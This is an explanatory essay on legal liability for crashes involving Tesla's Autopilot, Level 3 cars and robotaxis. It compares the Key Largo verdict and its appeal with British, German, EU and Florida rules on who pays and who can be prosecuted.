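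Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. The judge did not reduce them by McGee's 67% share of the blame, because they punish Tesla for its own conduct. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a company can behave terribly and still contribute less to a crash than a reckless driver does, so whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages matters more than its share of the blame.

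Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its Supreme Court has compared this standard to the standard for manslaughter. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers were misusing Autopilot and did too little about it. Tesla replied that it had studied misuse and introduced lockouts in 2016 to deter it.

Tesla also relied on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeal court ruled earlier in 2025 that another family could not seek punitive damages over a crash in a 2018 Model 3. That court considered Autopilot state of the art and found that it met all industry and regulatory standards. Judge Bloom had distinguished the case before the trial because *Banner* appeared to include no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla says the evidence was practically the same in both cases. This may be Tesla's best argument,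 since federal courts that apply state law normally follow the state's own appeal courts.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending in early August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports Tesla. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), it and three trade associations argue that manufacturers will stop adding safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out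 others.

This concern is reasonable, but it depends on Autopilot being a safety feature, and Cicchino's study of Nissans and BMWs found no reduction in crashes from Level 2 systems. If other Level 2 systems perform similarly, discouraging them might make driving less convenient without causing more deaths.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Georgia and Alabama, also wants the court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court does not, they ask it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Florida law has such a cap, but the two sides disagree about whether it applies to the full compensation or only Tesla's share. Based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, so the award would stand. Based on Tesla's share, it would be $127.71 million, which would reduce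 the total to about $170 million.

Tesla argues that only the defendant's share should count, and gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for $300,000 of harm. The company would owe $3,000 in compensation, but under the plaintiffs' reading it could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to no more than its share of the compensation, which would make the total about $85 million. If the court struck out the punitive damages, $42.57 million would remain.

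### Who holds the evidence

Much of what the jury knew about the last minute before McGee's crash came from the car. Its records showed where his foot was, whether his hands were on the wheel, what warnings he received and what objects the cameras had detected. Investigators can estimate a car's speed from skid marks and damage, but they need its software records to find out whether it had detected an obstacle such as the Tahoe. The manufacturer designs those records and often has the only tools that can read them.

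Missing records usually hurt the claimant, who has to prove the case. Under a Florida rule that Tesla cites, the judge must rule for the defendant if the evidence on causation is speculative or, at best, evenly balanced. Suppose a pedestrian's family says the car accelerated by itself, the manufacturer says the driver pressed the pedal, and the data have disappeared. If nothing else favours either account, the family loses, even if the manufacturer did nothing dishonest.

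The two sides in the Key Largo case disagree about what happened to the data. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, told a Bloomberg podcast that Tesla's data from the crash had been deleted and that a forensics specialist had recovered them. She said the recovered data showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle and, several seconds ahead, the end of the road, but had planned a path straight ahead into the wilderness. Tesla attached a transcript of the podcast to its motion.

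Tesla denies any cover-up and says the plaintiffs' experts confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. It also says the car detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", software that collects data for developing future features and cannot steer or brake. If so, the detection does not show that the 2019 car could have stopped safely. Jurors still learned that the car had detected the Tahoe and not braked, which may have influenced them.

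According to Tesla's motion, Judge Bloom found that the company had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. She also ruled that its handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, because it had nothing to do with how Benavides and Angulo were hurt. However, she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the handling of the data showed Tesla knew its system was defective. Cummings, who was a witness and not a juror, said on the podcast that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, the jury awarded them on grounds the judge had ruled out.

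The records helped both sides. Without them, Tesla would have found it harder to prove that McGee was pressing the accelerator, and the plaintiffs could not have shown that the car had detected the Tahoe. The NTSB wants all new Level 2 cars to keep automation records, but injured people would benefit only if they could get the data promptly and have someone independent read it.

### When the driver overrides the system

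NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal 2026 crash in Texas had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). NHTSA is also investigating.

Such a finding helps a manufacturer argue that the driver caused the crash, but it doesn't decide who is liable. McGee had overridden his car's cruise control, and the jury still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. A court would also want to know when and why the driver took over. One driver might press the accelerator because he is in a hurry, while another grabs the wheel because the car is heading for a barrier. Both have overridden the system, but in the second case the software may have created the emergency.

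### Why most cases leave no precedent

Few of these disputes reach a jury. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School. Tesla settled the lawsuit over the Mountain View driver's death just before trial. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could not tell the jury that the two had chosen to use Autopilot and then failed to supervise it.

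Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the Key Largo trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If we ignore legal costs and the effect on other cases, and assume the only possible outcomes were a $243 million verdict and no liability, rejecting the offer made financial sense only if Tesla thought its chance of losing was below about 25%. The verdict gave Tesla a reason to raise that estimate for similar cases. It has since settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*.

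Settlements give injured people money sooner and spare them the risk of losing. But when a case settles, no court decides whether the design was defective, so the next plaintiff has to argue that question from the beginning. The Key Largo verdict does not bind other juries either. A published decision by the Eleventh Circuit would guide federal judges who apply Florida law, but the Florida Supreme Court would have final authority over what that law requires.

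## Who is liable when the system itself is driving?

Tesla's main defence in the Key Largo case was that George McGee should have been watching the road. A manufacturer can't make that argument about a driver who was watching a film in a Level 3 car, because the car is designed to let her look away. Once the car signals her to take over, she has a duty to respond, but the car keeps driving for several seconds while she gets ready. Legal systems differ on who is liable for a crash during those seconds.

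### Four seconds after the request

Suppose the woman with the film owns her car, has insured it and keeps its software up to date. The car detects the cones and asks her to take over. She looks up but doesn't touch the controls. Four seconds after the request, the car misjudges the edge of the roadworks and seriously injures a road worker.

The driver is slow, but not unusually so. In the lognormal example of takeover times, about 16% of drivers have not acted after four seconds. The car's failure is more serious, because a Level 3 system should keep driving safely while it waits for the driver to take over.

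| | Who pays the road worker | Whom the payer can pursue | Whom prosecutors can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, once its 2024 Act is fully in force | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | The manufacturer, if the car was defective, or anyone else liable | Not the driver for the collision, if she had more than four seconds to respond; the company, if it hid safety information |
| Germany | The owner's insurer, without proof of fault | The manufacturer, if the car was defective | The driver, if she delayed culpably; individual employees, if they were negligent |
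| EU product liability directive | The manufacturer, if the car was defective | The maker of a defective component | Nobody, because the directive covers only compensation |
| Florida, as an American example | Whoever the worker can show was at fault or made a defective product | Usually nobody, because each defendant pays only its own share | The driver, if her conduct was criminal |

The directive works alongside each member state's traffic law, so a road worker in Germany could use both.

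### Britain: an immunity that runs out

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a system for authorising self-driving cars. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 3 car could pass that test, but a Level 2 car could not, however well it drives.

Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is driving. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car prompts her to take over, this immunity continues through a "transition period", by the end of which she should have taken control. After that, she is answerable for the driving even if she hasn't.

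Whether prosecutors could charge her over a crash at four seconds therefore depends on the length of the transition period, which the Act doesn't fix. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes ten seconds as the de facto international benchmark, citing UN Regulation 157, although that figure is the car's usual minimum wait before it begins to stop and doesn't guarantee the driver ten seconds. The woman would still have had six seconds of immunity left under a ten-second period, but would have lost it one second before the crash under a three-second period.

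Even then she might have a defence, because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* preserves the immunity if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. She would have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. To rely on the basic immunity, however, she must herself prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended.

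She could hardly prove that without the car's data. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose proposals led to the Act, recommended that cars record when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request or detects a collision. The Department for Transport is considering whether to require companies to keep these records for 39 months, which covers the three years in which people can normally sue for injury, plus three months to retrieve the data.

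The Act also covers late handovers. Suppose she grabs the wheel after three seconds and the car hits the worker one second later because of how it was already moving. She is no longer the user-in-charge, but she keeps the immunity unless her own driving in that second fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. In the story by Beckers and colleagues, the driver, Robyn, had to take over immediately. She would have a good defence under this rule if her car had been an authorised Level 3 model, though most people who read the story would probably have been less forgiving than the Act.

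The immunity covers only the driving, so the woman must still be awake, sober, licensed and in the driver's seat. She may watch a film on the car's own screen, but according to the Department for Transport, the ban on using a mobile phone still applies. If she had been holding one, prosecutors could charge her for that even if they couldn't charge her for the collision.

### What the British company risks

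Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. Prosecutors would not charge this company with careless driving in the woman's place. Regulators could fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. A single traffic infraction allows the government to suspend the authorisation but does not require it to.

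The company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information when required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned about. A company can't go to prison, so these terms matter mainly for individuals. For example, an engineer who destroyed test results about roadworks to keep them from the regulator could face the longer sentence, and a senior manager who consented to the company's original offence could face the shorter one.

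These offences punish deception about a risk, not the decision to take it. If the company had reported that its software misjudges the edge of roadworks once in so many million kilometres, and the government had authorised the car anyway, the company would have committed none of them. Philosophers who hold managers culpable for knowingly selling a dangerous system might find this too lenient. But the arrangement gives a company a strong reason to report what it knows and makes the government share the decision about which risks are acceptable.

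### How the British insurer pays

Compensation comes from an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured. The road worker does not have to show that the driver was careless or the software defective, only that the car at least partly caused the accident. If he had stepped outside the cones without looking, the court could reduce his compensation.

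The insurer must also pay the woman if she was hurt, which ordinary motor insurance would not do for a driver who crashed by herself. She loses this right if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate.

If the owner had ignored a software update that she knew was critical to safety, and this had caused the crash, her policy could exclude her own injuries. The insurer would still have to pay the road worker but could then recover the money from her, as far as the policy allows.

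After paying the injured worker, the insurer can pursue anyone who would have been liable to him, including the car's manufacturer. It would have to prove its case under ordinary negligence or product liability law. The difficult dispute over whether the software was defective is then between two companies that can afford experts, and the worker already has his money. If the insurer recovers more than it paid him, he receives the difference.

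### What applies in Britain now

The insurer-pays rule has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. The criminal immunity is not yet available, because the government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. That approval was still to come in October 2026, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, an article by the technology industry's trade association, techUK. The draft statement sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of an average driver.

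The law firm CMS expects the whole scheme to be working in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Until then, someone who watched a film at the wheel on a British motorway would legally be an ordinary driver who wasn't watching the road.

Two other parts of the Act take effect sooner. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reports that permits for automated taxis and buses have been possible since 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle that the government hasn't recognised as able to drive itself.

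### Germany: the driver remains the driver

German law reaches a similar result for the road worker without a special rule for automated cars. A vehicle's owner is liable for injuries that result from its operation, even if the owner did nothing wrong. ACE (2023), a German motoring club, points out that automated driving functions don't remove this liability. The worker can claim directly from the owner's insurer.

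The German rule is simpler than the British one in that the worker doesn't have to establish whether the woman or the software was driving, because the owner is liable in either case. But the law caps the owner's no-fault liability, at €10 million for deaths and injuries when an automated function caused the accident. The German rule also does less for the woman. If she was hurt, she probably couldn't use it, since it excludes people who were operating the vehicle, and she would have to pursue the manufacturer.

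Under section 1a of the German Road Traffic Act, someone who switches on an automated driving function remains the driver even while the car steers itself. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic as long as they stay alert enough to take over. When the system prompts them to take over, they must do so *unverzüglich*, which German civil law defines as "without culpable delay". They must also take over unprompted if it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving.

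A court would have to decide whether four seconds was a culpable delay, which depends on what she did in that time. She may have done what the law asks if she was looking up, finding the worker and checking her mirror, but not if she was finishing the scene. In a civil case, the driver is presumed to be at fault and has to show that she wasn't. In a criminal case for negligent injury, prosecutors would have to prove her fault. Germany has no criminal liability for companies, so prosecutors could charge only individuals at the manufacturer.

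British law protects the driver from prosecution for the car's driving for a fixed period, while German courts assess how she used the time. The British rule is easier to predict, but the German rule better distinguishes drivers who were trying from those who weren't. The drawback of the German rule is that a driver only finds out afterwards, in court, how her conduct is judged.

### The EU directive: easier claims against the maker

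Under both systems, someone may eventually have to prove that the car was defective. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this easier for cars that manufacturers put on the market after 9 December 2026. A car that reached the market in summer 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, even if it crashes in 2032.

The new directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in updates under their control. When judging whether a product was defective, courts may consider its ability to keep learning after it was sold. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It may also have to do so if technical complexity makes proof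 excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

In Florida, a claimant loses if their evidence and the manufacturer's are evenly balanced. Under the directive, the same claimant might win, particularly if the evidence is balanced because the manufacturer won't hand over its data.

The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the road worker by pointing out that the driver responded slowly. It could recover part of the money from her afterwards, if national law allows, but it would bear the risk that she can't pay. Under that rule, a court that found Autopilot defective in the Key Largo case would have made Tesla liable for all of the compensation instead of a third. But the directive provides no punitive damages, which made up most of what Tesla owed.

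Manufacturers can still escape liability for learned software if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence might cover Matthias's galloping robot dog, but probably not software that misjudges roadworks, since a manufacturer can test for that.

### The United States: fifty sets of rules

The American road worker would have to sue under the law of the state where the crash happened, using the claims that Angulo and Benavides's family brought against Tesla. No general rule requires an insurer to pay before liability is settled. A Florida jury would divide the fault between the woman and the manufacturer.

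Florida's traffic law treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, even with a person in the driver's seat. This should protect the woman from a traffic ticket for what the car did before she took over. A jury in the civil case could still find that she reacted too slowly, and the rule applies to the traffic code, not to every crime a prosecutor might consider. Naming the software as the operator also leaves open which company should pay a fine, since software can't pay one.

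Uncertainty about who is liable matters more where drivers carry little insurance. Britain requires motorists to carry unlimited cover for injuries to other people, while California requires only $30,000 per injured person. In California, a seriously injured worker with a strong claim against an ordinary driver may therefore collect little, which gives him a reason to sue the manufacturer even if its share of the fault is smaller.

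Congress regulates vehicle safety, and the states handle licensing, traffic rules and most liability. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their system is safe enough. It would not create a compensation scheme like Britain's. Under existing federal law, meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability in court.

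### Robotaxis: advising a car and driving one

A robotaxi has no driver to send a takeover request to. If its software can't handle a situation, it can request guidance from someone in an operations centre, who may be on another continent.

Like SAE International, the Department for Transport separates remote assistants, who advise the car, from remote drivers, who steer and brake it. It says assistance should never be critical to safety. Remote driving brings problems that assistance mostly avoids, such as a lost connection, a delayed picture or a poor sense of what is around the vehicle. The department thinks remote driving could be useful at low speed, for instance to move a broken-down car to the side of the road.

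Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines. The connection delay was typically about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, before the assistant has begun to react. That delay would seriously handicap someone steering, but it hardly matters to someone telling a stationary car that a bag is empty. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff could also drive a car at low speed as a last resort.

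One assistant for every 43 cars can be enough. If each car needed 30 seconds of help an hour, 3,000 cars would keep only 25 assistants busy. But many cars may need help at once for the same reason. If a quarter of them each needed 30 seconds of help every five minutes, the fleet would need about 94 assistants, and 70 would fall steadily behind.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from remote staff first and stood in the road while they waited. The company said a spike in these requests caused delays that added to the congestion. A fleet's average staffing figure is little help in judging whether it has enough staff for such a surge, and outsiders can't judge whether it has enough for an ordinary evening without knowing how often cars request help.

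### Who answers for a robotaxi

Under the British scheme, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a driverless journey. It may hire another firm to provide the remote staff, but it remains legally responsible. A queue of unanswered requests would therefore be the operator's failure, even if the remote staff were all working as fast as possible.

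Suppose an assistant tells a car that a concrete block is an empty bag, and a passenger is injured when the car drives over it. The car was still driving itself, so under the 2018 Act its insurer would pay. The insurer might then recover the money from the operator if the assistant had been careless or badly trained. If a remote driver had steered the car into the block, a person would have been controlling it, and the rule that the insurer pays would not seem to apply. The passenger would then need to bring an ordinary negligence claim, normally against the driver's employer and its insurer.

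A remote driver would need a driving licence and could presumably be prosecuted for bad driving like any other driver. A remote assistant's liability is less clear. Someone who handles requests from dozens of cars, sees each for half a minute and never touches the controls could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. The Department for Transport has asked for evidence on training, working hours and how many cars one assistant should support, but the rules do not exist yet.

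Germany's law on Level 4 vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off from outside and approve manoeuvres that it proposes, but who does not steer. The owner must make sure that someone does this job. A 2026 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists the supervisor as a new party that may be liable, alongside the owner and the manufacturer.

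The passenger has the fewest duties. She does not have to watch the road or be able to drive, and she could claim compensation for her injuries without showing who was at fault. She would lose part of that compensation if she had contributed to the accident, for example by opening a door into traffic.

Since 3 September 2026, Uber has offered London's first robotaxi rides, in cars that run on software from Wayve, a British company. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), the cars hold private hire licences, which legally require a human driver, and nobody has used the new permits for driverless services.

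A safety driver may well make the street safer, but may also weaken an injured person's claim. The 2018 Act applies only when the car is in a mode that nobody needs to monitor. According to Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), a safety driver's presence would appear to exclude the insurer-pays rule entirely, though the answer depends on how the vehicle operates. If so, a pedestrian hit by a supervised robotaxi would have to prove that someone was negligent, unlike one hit by an authorised car with nobody in it.

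### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew Level 3

Mercedes and BMW both sold Level 3 systems in Germany and withdrew them in 2026. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, and BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from its updated 7 Series. There is little evidence that liability was the reason, though it is a plausible one because responsibility is uncertain in the seconds after a takeover request.

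Germany had defined the driver's duties in 2017, several years before either system went on sale. The owner's insurer paid victims first, as it does for other cars. No German court had imposed anything like the Key Largo verdict over a Level 3 crash. The new EU directive increases manufacturers' exposure to liability, and it takes effect close to the time of the withdrawals. But it also applies to Level 2 software, so manufacturers cannot avoid it by switching from Level 3 to Level 2.

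Weak demand and high costs explain more. Each system added about €6,000 to the price. Both needed suitable motorways and decent weather, and BMW's worked only up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway means in traffic jams, while Mercedes's worked only up to 95 km/h. A buyer who met those conditions for half an hour a week over five years would pay about €46 for each of the 130 hours in which she could look away from the road. Many people would rather have a cheaper Level 2 system that helps on far more roads, even though they have to watch it.

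By a similar rough calculation, the direct cost of liability could be small. At an average of 40 km/h, she covers 5,200 kilometres in those 130 hours. If the system caused one injury costing €2 million every 100 million kilometres, the expected cost for her car would be €104, less than 2% of the price of the option. If the system were ten times as dangerous, the cost would be about €1,040, which a manufacturer would notice. These rates are invented, and nobody has enough data on Level 3 driving to measure the real ones.

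However, liability is hard to separate from the other costs. A Level 3 car needs extra sensors and backup brakes and steering because nobody is watching the road, and a manufacturer that economised on them would struggle to defend itself after a crash. A Level 3 system is also easier to call defective. If it fails to detect a road worker, it has failed at its intended task, whereas the maker of a Level 2 system can reply that noticing the worker was the driver's job. Fear of such claims may have made Level 3 systems more expensive and restricted them to low speeds, which made them hard to sell. A carmaker would also have little reason to mention lawsuits when announcing a withdrawal, so the absence of such statements is weak evidence that liability played no part.

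Neither company has ruled out Level 3. An owner who paid for a system that worked at 130 km/h on most motorways could look away from the road for many more hours. But the car would also be moving much faster when the system prompted her to take over, and it would travel 144 metres in the four seconds before she responded.
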